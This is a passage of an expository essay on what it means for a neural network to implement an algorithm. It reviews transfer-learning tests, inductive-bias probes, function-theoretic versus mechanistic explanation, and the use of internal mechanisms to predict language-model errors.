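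The number of adjustments depends on which constants we count. 2(x+1) is the same as 2(1·x+1), and changing the unwritten 1 to 2 gives 2(2x+1), or 4x+2, in one adjustment instead of two. The hand-built network that adds one first has such a constant, because the weight on its input is 1. Doubling that weight gives 4x+2, and doubling the output weight gives 4x+4, so both are one weight away. Morrison's prediction may still be right for this network. Gradient descent changes all the weights at once, and raising the output weight raises the constant along with the slope, which makes 4x+4 easier to learn and 4x+2 harder. But then the prediction depends on how gradient descent works, and the number of adjustments in the formula is only a rough guide to that.

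### A hundred small networks

Morrison first reported a test of the idea in a short conference abstract in August 2024. The test used two networks of the shape described earlier, which started from different random weights. Once both had learned 2x+2, Morrison fine-tuned them, or trained them further from their learned weights, on six other mappings. The first network was faster at 4x+4, 8x+8 and 12x+12, and the second was faster at 4x+2, 8x+2 and 12x+2. By Morrison's definition, the first network does not implement 2x+2 but might implement 2(x+1), and the reverse is true of the second.

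Two toy networks can't show how common such differences are. *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm* (Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters, 2025) reports results for a hundred networks of the same shape, trained on 2x+2 for inputs from −50 to 50. Each network was fine-tuned on six pairs of mappings, from 4x+2 and 4x+4 up to 20x+2 and 20x+20. A network counted as learning one mapping in a pair faster if its loss on that mapping was lower for more than 60% of the batches of examples in the first pass through the data, ignoring batches after both losses had settled. A network was labeled with a procedure only if its results indicated that procedure in at least five of the six pairs.

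They also trained networks to classify images containing one of four shapes, such as a square or a circle. The correct label depended on which of two groups the shape belonged to and on other features such as colour and size. A network could detect the shapes in a group jointly or detect each shape separately. A network with joint detectors should be slow to learn a new grouping, because it would first have to learn to tell apart shapes that it had treated alike.

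| Task | Networks given one label | Networks given the other | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x+2 | 13 double first | 54 add first | 33 |
| Flat shapes | 29 joint | 24 separate | 7 |
| Three-dimensional shapes | 20 joint | 36 separate | 4 |

The 67 labels among a hundred networks on the 2x+2 task show that the networks differ in a fairly stable way, but not whether they differ in their algorithm. If each pair of mappings were an independent coin flip, a network would have a 21.9% chance of getting a label, and 67 labels would be almost impossible. But the pairs are not independent, because a network that learns 8x+8 faster than 8x+2 will probably also learn 10x+10 faster than 10x+2, whatever the reason.

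Most of the labelled networks learned 4x+4 faster than 4x+2, and one simple alternative explanation, that they started closer to 4x+4, fails. If the inputs are evenly spread, a network that computes 2x+2 perfectly starts with a mean squared error of about 3,333 on 4x+2 and 3,337 on 4x+4, so it starts slightly closer to 4x+2.

Morrison and colleagues could not find the difference by other methods. The networks' accuracy did not predict their labels, even on inputs between 500 and 600. A linear probe could read both 2x and x+1 perfectly from every layer, since either value determines the other. A classifier trained to predict the label from a network's 101 weights and constants was right at most 65% of the time, while always guessing "adds first" would be right for 54 of the hundred networks. That failure is weak evidence, however, because the classifier had only eighty networks to learn from,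 and Morrison and colleagues accept that more might help.

On the images, probes for the individual shapes did about equally well on networks with either label. This should have been an easier case, because joint and separate detectors pass on different information. If a network treats squares and circles alike, we might expect its later layers to retain less about which of the two it was shown. The "joint" networks had apparently kept the distinction and were only slower to use it, which is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the label.

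### From orbits to forces

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) also fine-tunes networks on new tasks, but examines what a network learns rather than how fast. Many functions fit a small set of examples, and the ones a learner tends to arrive at are its inductive bias. The paper's "inductive bias probe" fine-tunes a network on many small sets of examples and checks whether its extrapolations depend on the quantities that appear in a given theory.

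Their main experiment uses Newton's theory. Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of the planets from geometrical rules, such as that each orbit is an ellipse. Newton later derived those rules from laws of force and motion that also apply to much else. Vafa and colleagues trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is an exact fit. When it predicted one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planets had not moved.

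They then fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, the size of this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. Fine-tuned on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly.

In a larger test with 10,000 simulated systems, they used symbolic regression to look for the law behind the model's predictions. This method searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five samples of 1,000 predictions each and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. For comparison, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that predicts from the two most similar examples. Symbolic regression on that method's predictions recovered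 Newton's law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues say that the model extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the model missed Newton's law. All five samples came from one fine-tuned model with a single learned function. If that model's predictions don't follow any simple formula, a search for formulas may well return a different one for each sample. The comparison shows only that the search works on accurate predictions.

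A planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass, so nobody, not even Newton, could work out the force on it from the orbit alone. The researchers allowed for this by including two true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a second model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

These results are good evidence that the model did not use forces to predict orbits, at least not in a form it could reuse after fine-tuning. They don't show how it did predict them. It may have learned something like Kepler's ellipses, which would have worked well for the original task. The researchers themselves generated the training orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse without calculating a force.

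### Boards that allow the same moves

Vafa and colleagues got a more detailed result with the board game Othello. They trained five kinds of network to predict the next move from the moves so far, and every network's top prediction was legal at least 99% of the time. Different orders of play can lead to the same board, so a network that keeps track of the board should treat games that reach the same board alike when it learns something new.

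To test this, the researchers labelled each board 0 or 1 at random, fine-tuned the networks on 100 labelled examples, and recorded their predictions for other games. They scored the networks on a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect). The Transformer scored 0.703 for giving the same label to games with the same board, and 0.624 for distinguishing games with different boards. A Transformer that had not been trained on Othello before the fine-tuning scored 0.708 and 0.843 on the same two measures.

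The trained Transformer was more likely to confuse two boards if they had the same legal moves. Its score for distinguishing such boards was 0.458, compared with 0.625 for boards with different legal moves. This is understandable, because the model should make much the same prediction about what comes next for two boards with the same legal moves.

Results on other new tasks were more favourable. Asked which player had more tiles on the board, the Transformer trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. It is hard to see how training could have helped so much without teaching the network a good deal about the board. Random labels may be a poor test of this knowledge, because knowing what is on each square helps a network count tiles but not predict a label chosen at random. Networks that scored better on the probe also tended to do better on natural tasks like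 counting tiles, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97.

The probe has the advantage of not depending on how a network encodes the board. When researchers try to read the board from a network's internal states, their results depend on whether they look for "black" and "white" or for "mine" and "yours". The probe depends only on which games the network treats alike. This also means it could not distinguish 2x+2 from 2(x+1), since two inputs have the same value of 2x exactly when they have the same value of x+1. Morrison's test can distinguish them only by using the speed of learning, which depends on more than the network.

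### The same weights under two learning rules

Morrison and colleagues illustrate this dependence with a tiny hand-built network. It multiplies the input by 2, multiplies a constant 1 by another weight of 2, and adds the results. Anyone who looked inside would say that it doubles and then adds two. With ordinary gradient descent on the squared error, it learned 4x+2 faster than 4x+4. When the researchers added a penalty on the difference between the two weights, it learned 4x+4 faster. The penalty keeps the weights close together, so they tend to move together from 2 to 4, which gives 4x+4, rather than separate to 4 and 2, which gives 4x+2.

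Before the fine-tuning, the network had the same weights in both cases and would have responded in the same way to any input or intervention. If learning speed defines the algorithm, two companies could download the same weights and have networks that implement different algorithms, just because they plan to use different training software.

Morrison accepts that, under the definition, a network's algorithm depends on its learning rule and training data, but thinks this is less objectionable than it first appears. The argument is in a longer manuscript that was still unpublished in 2025. Morrison's paper with Kriegeskorte and Peters presents the problem as a dilemma. If a network implements an algorithm by having parts that match the algorithm's steps, their method attributes algorithms that we have no reason to think are there. If it does so by having the right learning profile, it can implement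 an algorithm without any such parts. They do not choose between these options. They suggest that researchers might work backwards from the labels to find matching parts, and that the tiny network may be a special case because of its size and unusual learning rule.

In the abstract of a talk with the same title as the paper, *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, Morrison (2025) describes the target more narrowly as a system's "cognitive psychology algorithm". If this is a different kind of algorithm from the one interpretability researchers look for, a network could have both, and the two methods would not conflict. But anyone who claims that a network "implements 2(x+1)" would then need to specify which kind they mean.

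A less drastic view is that learning speed can be evidence that a network implements an algorithm, even if implementing the algorithm doesn't consist in learning quickly. Morrison and colleagues trace their method to the psychologist Edward Tolman, who observed in 1948 that animals that had wandered around a maze were quicker to learn a route between two points in it. Tolman concluded from their speed that they had already learned a map, and we can accept that inference without supposing that having a map just means learning quickly.

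On this view, the dependence on the learning rule is a complication rather than a paradox. A network's learning profile depends on both its weights and its learning rule, so we can draw conclusions about the weights only if we know how the rule would change a network with each procedure. Researchers could find this out by compiling many networks that double first and many that add first, giving them all the same fine-tuning, and checking whether the test labels them correctly. Until they do, we know only that the 54 networks labelled 2(x+1) learn as we would expect an adding-first network to learn, and that expectation rests on a count of adjustments that is open to question.

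The definition is also hard to apply to networks that no longer learn. Morrison and colleagues mention that the network responsible for low-level vision might be fixed, and say that we would then have to use other methods. That is sensible advice about evidence, but if the definition itself depends on learning, a network would stop implementing its algorithm when its training stops, even though its outputs stay exactly the same. A defender could appeal to how the network would learn if training resumed, but the tiny network shows that the answer depends on which learning rule we imagine.

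Some networks can still adapt when their weights are fixed. A language model can pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, and Vafa and colleagues count this as a way of applying a model to new data. They gave three models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's position at 450 times and the size of the force on it at ten of those times. The prompt explained that the planet was orbiting the sun, but not that the ten numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other times were poor, although their training data included a lot of physics. This test measures only whether a model uses Newton's law on a column of unlabelled numbers, and a model that fails it may still be able to state the law when asked.

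## What an input-output description explains and what it leaves out

The Transformer trained on simulated orbits predicts planetary positions almost perfectly, and nobody knows how. Some philosophers would say we have explained very little about it until we find out. Others think identifying the function a system computes can itself be an explanation, even when we don't know how the system works internally. The disagreement began over explanations of the brain, where scientists often know what a circuit does long before they know how.

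### Naming the function

Egan (2017), in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, argues that naming the mathematical function a system computes can explain a capacity such as seeing or reaching. On her account, the system sees or reaches by computing that function in its normal environment.

One of her examples is edge detection in Marr's theory of vision. According to the theory, the visual system takes the pattern of light intensities reaching the eye and computes a function of it called the Laplacian of a Gaussian, which blurs the image slightly and then picks out the places where brightness changes abruptly. A simplified version, for a single row of points and without the blurring, adds the intensities of a point's two neighbours and subtracts twice the point's own.

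| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Result | – | 0 | 40 | −40 | 0 | – |

The result changes from positive to negative between points 3 and 4, where the brightness jumps. This arithmetic isn't specific to vision and would work equally well on a row of share prices. It helps an animal see only because, in our world, sharp changes in brightness that appear at several scales usually mark a physical change, such as one in depth or lighting.

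Her other main example is the brainstem circuit that integrates eye velocity to find eye position. People can hold their eyes still for twenty seconds or more in complete darkness, so the brain must keep a record of where the eyes are pointing. The leading hypothesis is that a recurrent network adds or subtracts a signal for each movement, depending on its direction, and holds the running total. Once we know that the circuit integrates, what looked like a miscellaneous list of inputs and outputs makes sense, and we can predict outputs nobody has recorded.

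Egan thinks such explanations are powerful because they are abstract. A calculator and a brain almost certainly add by different methods, but if we know that both add, we can predict how each will respond to a huge range of inputs. The mathematical description also provides a standard of correctness. We can explain why someone's hand overshot a cup by saying that their motor system miscalculated the distance, but we couldn't identify a miscalculation from a description of the neurons alone.

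### The mechanists' objection

New mechanist philosophers reply that a mathematical description of what a system does restates what needs explaining. David Kaplan formulates their requirement as the model-to-mechanism-mapping (3M) constraint: a model explains something to the extent that its variables correspond to parts and activities of the underlying mechanism, and its equations to causal relations among those parts. Kaplan thinks that without this constraint we could not tell a model of how the brain works from a model of how it might have worked. Richmond's *How Computation Explains* quotes an older form of the complaint from Herbert Simon and Allen Newell: we don't understand a conjuring trick just because we can predict that a rabbit will come out of the hat.

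*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* raises a similar objection to some descriptions of language models, under the name "Re-description Fallacy". Saying that a model predicts the next word is too abstract to settle a dispute about the causes of its behaviour, and saying that it multiplies matrices is too detailed.

Egan answers that the 3M constraint would disqualify good science. In the eye-position network, any unit can receive input, but only the network as a whole records the position, by settling into one of a line of stable states. If a "part" must be smaller than the whole network, no part corresponds to the model's output variable, even though researchers can explain in detail how the network works.

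This objection is fair if the constraint is read strictly, but people who study artificial networks rarely read it that way. When they rotate a layer before intervening on it, they let a variable correspond to a direction in the activity of the whole layer. A variable could likewise correspond to a position along a line of stable states. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) describes a looser constraint, 3M++, which Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed in 2024. It doesn't require a model's internal structure to be identical to the target's. Kaplan himself told Egan that only some of a model's variables need to correspond to parts. The eye-position network can satisfy the constraint when it is read this way, but it is still disputed whether naming the function explains anything when we know almost nothing about the network's internal workings.

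Egan thinks it does. Kepler's laws describe the planets, but the planets don't compute them, whereas her models claim that a device computes a function and thereby produces the behaviour. The trouble is that she says a system computes addition just in case there is a suitable mapping from its physical states to numbers. This is close to what Cummins calls instantiating a function, and a planet's successive positions can be mapped to numbers too. Egan adds that the solar system has no cognitive capacity to explain, which is true, but it is a difference in what we want to know, not in what the two systems do. (According to Richmond, Egan regards a mapping as only a necessary condition for a successful computational explanation. That helps, but we then need to know what else is required.)

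The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests, because Egan agrees that an explanation isn't complete until it specifies the algorithm and the hardware. But she argues that an incomplete explanation can still explain. For example, the fact that someone started a forest fire on purpose explains the fire, even if we know nothing about the chemistry of burning wood.

### When the function was the training target

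Egan's case does not carry over easily to a network trained to compute the function in question. In her form of explanation, the capacity being explained differs from the function computed. For example, researchers discovered that computing a Laplacian helps an animal find edges. For a network trained on sums, the capacity is giving correct sums and the function is addition, so the explanation would be that the network adds by computing addition.

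The name also supports predictions less well than a function neuroscientists attribute to a circuit. They infer the function from the circuit's behaviour and drop it if the behaviour doesn't fit. People call a network an adder because it was trained on addition, often before testing it on much else. But the learned function may differ from the target, as it did in the small network that returned 17.46 for an input of 50, so the name needs the same testing as a hypothesis about a brain.

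Function-theoretic explanation becomes informative again when we look at a larger system or a smaller part. A language model that says what a basket of shopping costs may do so by computing addition, in which case the task it performs is different from the function it computes. The network that adds modulo 113 does so by computing sines and cosines of angles, which nobody trained it to do. This finding makes sense of many internal measurements, much as "it's an integrator" made sense of the brainstem circuit, even though nobody knows how the network multiplies the sines and cosines. It is the kind of explanation Egan defends, because it identifies a step without giving the mechanism, but researchers had to look inside the network to find it.

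### Explaining the recipe instead

A network also gives correct sums because somebody trained it to. This explanation is causal, but it explains how the network came to be as it is. Lillicrap and Kording think this is the best kind of explanation we have for large networks (*What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, 2019).

Lillicrap and Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network consists of millions of weights. They understand the code and can teach it to students, but they can't say how the trained network decides that a picture shows a cat, except by pointing to the weights and the elementary operations. They conclude that we best understand a network through its architecture, its objective and its learning rule. These are also what an engineer needs to know to build a different network.

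They doubt that every skill can be condensed. There are 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, but a player who follows three rules cannot be beaten. Nobody knows of a comparable set of rules for Go. By their account, networks that classify the photographs in the ImageNet collection could not readily be compressed below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not make sense of even the compressed versions. Many facts about the world cannot be derived from general rules, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, so a network has to store them to use them.

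Lillicrap and Kording don't deny that trained networks implement algorithms, though they could easily be counted among the people in Morrison's survey of positions who reject algorithms as a way to understand networks. They allow that researchers may one day find compact descriptions of trained networks, perhaps in an intermediate language in which a programmer could write a Go-playing network directly. At their most pessimistic, they say that understanding a network trained on a complex task may be impossible, and that we might look for a proof of this. Even if it is impossible, the network could still implement an algorithm that is too long for anyone to grasp.

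Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, also start from the lack of short formulas. Many neurons in V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision, respond to edges at particular angles, and one short equation describes them fairly well. A reader can see from the equation what would happen to edge detection if some of the angles were missing. But we may never find such a formula for a deep network's weights. Cao and Yamins propose asking instead what the task and the architecture forced the network to become.

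Their evidence is that networks trained to sort photographs into a thousand categories also predict the responses of neurons in several visual areas of the primate brain, although nobody trained them on brain data. They picture all possible settings of the weights as a landscape, with better settings higher up. If the landscape has a single peak, any system that does the task well must resemble the one at the peak, and the task explains the resemblance. If there are many scattered peaks, the solution a system reached is largely an accident of its history. They think a difficult task shared by brain and network leaves few possible solutions.

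Cao and Yamins don't deny that networks implement algorithms either. They want to combine explanation by constraints with explanation by mechanism, the subject of their companion paper. They even call the vision networks "well-defined computational programs", although that may refer only to the forward pass.

How much the recipe explains depends on how many solutions it leaves open. For modular addition it leaves at least two, the Clock and the Pizza, and the strength of attention largely determines which one a network learns. This supports Lillicrap and Kording, because the architecture helps explain why networks learn different algorithms. But researchers had to find the two algorithms before they could ask why a network learns one rather than the other. When networks share a recipe and differ only in their random starting weights, as Morrison's hundred networks did, the recipe cannot explain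 why one learns 4x+4 faster and another 4x+2.

But the successes with arithmetic don't show that Lillicrap and Kording are wrong about photographs or Go. People already know short rules for addition, as they do for noughts and crosses.

*Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, by Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, offers guidelines for a related debate about whether deep networks explain the brain. One is to say what you are trying to explain before asking whether a model explains it. This helps here too, because the recipe explains why the network has these weights, while the algorithm explains how these weights turn 3 and 4 into 7.

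### Why the weights are not enough

We understand each part of a trained network and can measure it exactly, down to every weight, but we still don't understand how the network produces its outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this position to that of a physicist who could see and move every particle in the universe. Neuroscientists noticed the problem earlier. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) points out that we know all of an artificial network's connections, its learning rule and everything it encountered in training, and asks what it would mean to understand such a network.

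Morrison's network has eighty connections. A complete record of what it does with an input of 3 would list eighty multiplications, the additions and the non-linear steps, and end with a number close to 8. Every line would be true, but we could not tell from the record which lines mattered, or why the result was close to 8 and not 9. We would have to make another record to find out what happens with an input of 4.

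The weights let us predict any output, but only by carrying out the network's whole computation for one input at a time. This doesn't help much with questions about many inputs at once. To find out whether Claude's two pathways for addition ever give an answer that is off by exactly ten, we need to know how the pathways combine, because no list of individual runs would cover every sum.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression. A good explanation is shorter than the observations it covers and lets someone reproduce them or predict new ones. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long record of a pendulum's positions. They add that compression isn't enough, since a zip file is no easier to understand than the original file.

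Interpretability therefore depends on what they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. They argue that interpretability would be intractable if this were false. Lillicrap and Kording doubt the conjecture for complex tasks, and neither side claims to have a proof.

### Having an algorithm as having a short description

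One could go further and say that a network has an algorithm only if the algorithm can be described briefly. Seiller comes close to this by requiring algorithms to be succinct. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, counts a pattern in data as real if an algorithmic description of it is shorter than a list of the data and predicts the data much better than chance. Freeborn uses this standard to say when a network understands something in the world. If we apply it to the network itself, the network has an algorithm when a description much shorter than its weights predicts what it does.

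This fits several earlier findings. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when a network changes from memorising to generalising, its internal complexity, measured by description length, typically falls. The standard also allows for degrees, which suits the rules of thumb in language models, since they are shorter than a list of sums but much longer than the circular procedure.

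However, if we define a network's algorithm as the shortest description of its outputs, we get the target function back. For the network trained on remainders, that description is "add the two numbers and take the remainder modulo 113", which is shorter than the account with circles and cosines and at least as accurate about the answers. To get the algorithm, we also have to require the description to cover the network's intermediate states, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi do when they define a faithful explanation.

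Even a network that only looks up answers in a table has an algorithm, because table lookup is a procedure. It seems better to treat an algorithm's brevity as a measure of how much we gain by knowing it than as a test of whether the network has one.

### Treating networks as mechanisms

Rabiza (2026) argues in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* that the mechanists' approach to brains and cells also suits artificial networks. A mechanism consists of entities and their activities, organised so that together they produce something. In an image classifier, the entities include neurons, filters and circuits, and the activities include multiplying, applying ReLUs and pooling. To explain the classifier, researchers divide its task into simpler tasks (decomposition), find the parts that perform them (localisation) and, if they can, combine what they have learned into a working model (recomposition).

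Rabiza says single neurons are often the wrong parts to look for, because looking at one alone does not reveal what it contributes. The useful parts may be patterns that many neurons share. The explanation can stop wherever the people who need it find the parts unproblematic, so it does not have to continue down to the transistors. This is also a reasonable answer to the question Cummins left open about how fine-grained an explanation should be.

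Recomposition is the most demanding of these activities. Rabiza's example is a study by Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI of the neurons that respond to curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. They set out to describe the algorithm of the circuit these neurons form, then implement it from scratch in a new network. If a rebuilt circuit works, the description includes everything essential to the job. But a different procedure with the same outputs would work just as well, so showing which procedure the original circuit uses still requires intervening on it.

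Rabiza also lists backpropagation (the calculation behind gradient descent) and error minimisation among the activities of a network's parts during training. These explain how the network came to have its weights. Treating learning and the forward pass as separate mechanisms would be clearer, because a trained network can keep producing sums after it has stopped learning.

### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

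If knowing a network's algorithm tells us anything beyond what its outputs do, it should help us predict something that the outputs alone do not. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, mainly on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tried to predict, without consulting the correct answer, whether the model had answered a question correctly.

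The study tested the model on five tasks: judging whether an item's price fell between two limits, completing a sentence with the right one of two names, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and following an instruction. Each task also had two unfamiliar versions that changed something that should not matter, such as the currency, the language or the wording. The model's accuracy dropped on these versions, in one case from 98% to 71%.

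They compared several ways of predicting whether an answer was right:

- Confidence scores use the probabilities that the model gives to the words of its answer.
- Correctness probes learn to tell right answers from wrong ones by the model's internal state. As a baseline, the researchers placed them at the last word of the prompt, without regard to how the model does the task.
- Value probing uses a part of the model's state that holds a variable of the algorithm. The answer is suspect if the state does not clearly stand for any one value of that variable.
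- Counterfactual simulation tests whether the variable is doing its job.

In the task with names, counterfactual simulation checks the algorithm's variable that records whether the answer is the first name or the second. Suppose the model answers a new prompt with the second name. The researchers copy the part of its state that should hold this variable into a run on an old prompt about, say, Ann and Ben, which the model is known to get right. If the model then answers "Ben", the variable held "second". They repeat this with other old prompts, and the more often it works, the more likely they judge the new answer to be right. They found the relevant part of the state with a rotation, so the worry about overly permissive maps is less pressing here.

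The table gives the results for the task with prices. The score is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Familiar prompts | Changed currency |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the first words of the answer | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Probe at the last word of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Probe on the algorithm's variables | 0.955 | 0.693 |
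| Value probing | 0.888 | 0.777 |
| Counterfactual simulation, comparing the first words | 0.790 | 0.624 |
| Counterfactual simulation, comparing the answers | 0.907 | 0.856 |

On familiar prompts, a probe that ignored the algorithm was as good as any method. When the currency changed, the probe did little better than guessing, while the score for the better version of counterfactual simulation fell by only about 0.05. The probe had apparently relied on features that correlated with right answers in the familiar prompts but did not help produce them. Across all the tasks, counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten unfamiliar settings and improved the average score by 13.84% over the earlier methods.

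The advantage varied by task. On multiple-choice questions that contained distracting text, counterfactual simulation scored 0.810, against 0.770 for confidence. With rephrased instructions, it led by 0.772 to 0.739, a difference smaller than the margin of error. On familiar multiple-choice questions, confidence did slightly better. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because the questions share only their format, so the algorithm they tested for was very incomplete. In the task with prices, counterfactual simulation did no better than confidence unless it had a rule for recognising a "yes" or a "no" in the model's reply.

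A good match under intervention did not guarantee a good prediction of the model's mistakes either. Some states in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it then answers correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest that if two states match an algorithm's variable equally well, researchers should prefer the one that better predicts mistakes.

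A complete input-output profile already includes every answer a model would give, so knowledge of the model's internals could not improve predictions of its outputs. But nobody has the complete profile of a language model. In the experiment, knowledge of the algorithm improved predictions on inputs that were not in the sample, compared with using only the sampled outputs and the model's confidence in them. The researchers still had to run the model on each new prompt, so they were predicting whether an answer was right, not what it would be. A method that takes less work and uses only outputs would be to rephrase each question several times and check whether the answers agree. The main comparison does not include this method, so it is not clear how much of the advantage would remain.

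### What each claim needs

Researchers can therefore make several claims about a network that adds, and each needs different evidence. The claim "it computes addition" is the most ambiguous, because Cummins requires the network to execute a program for addition and Egan does not.

Identifying a network's algorithm and understanding it are also separate in practice. Researchers have good evidence for the algorithm a network uses to add modulo 113, but they have not explained its multiplication step, so they do not fully understand how the network adds. A student of arithmetic may understand the schoolbook method perfectly but wrongly believe that Claude uses it. In the table, understanding therefore requires both a correct algorithm and a person who can use it.

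| Claim | Evidence it needs | Predictions it permits |
|---|---|---|
| "It outputs sums" | Correct answers on a sample of inputs, read by a code fixed in advance | Mostly correct answers on inputs like those in the sample |
| "It computes addition" | Reason to think that the outputs are sums over a whole stated range and, in Cummins's sense, signs inside the network that it works them out in steps | Correct answers on untested inputs anywhere in that range |
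| "It uses this algorithm" | Internal states that match the algorithm's steps under intervention, by a simple map that fails on an untrained copy, and results that rule out rival algorithms | What happens when someone changes or removes an internal state, and which unfamiliar inputs are likely to cause mistakes |
| "We understand how it adds" | All the evidence for the algorithm, and an account of every important step that is short enough for a person to work through | Which kinds of sum it will get wrong and why, without running the network on each one |
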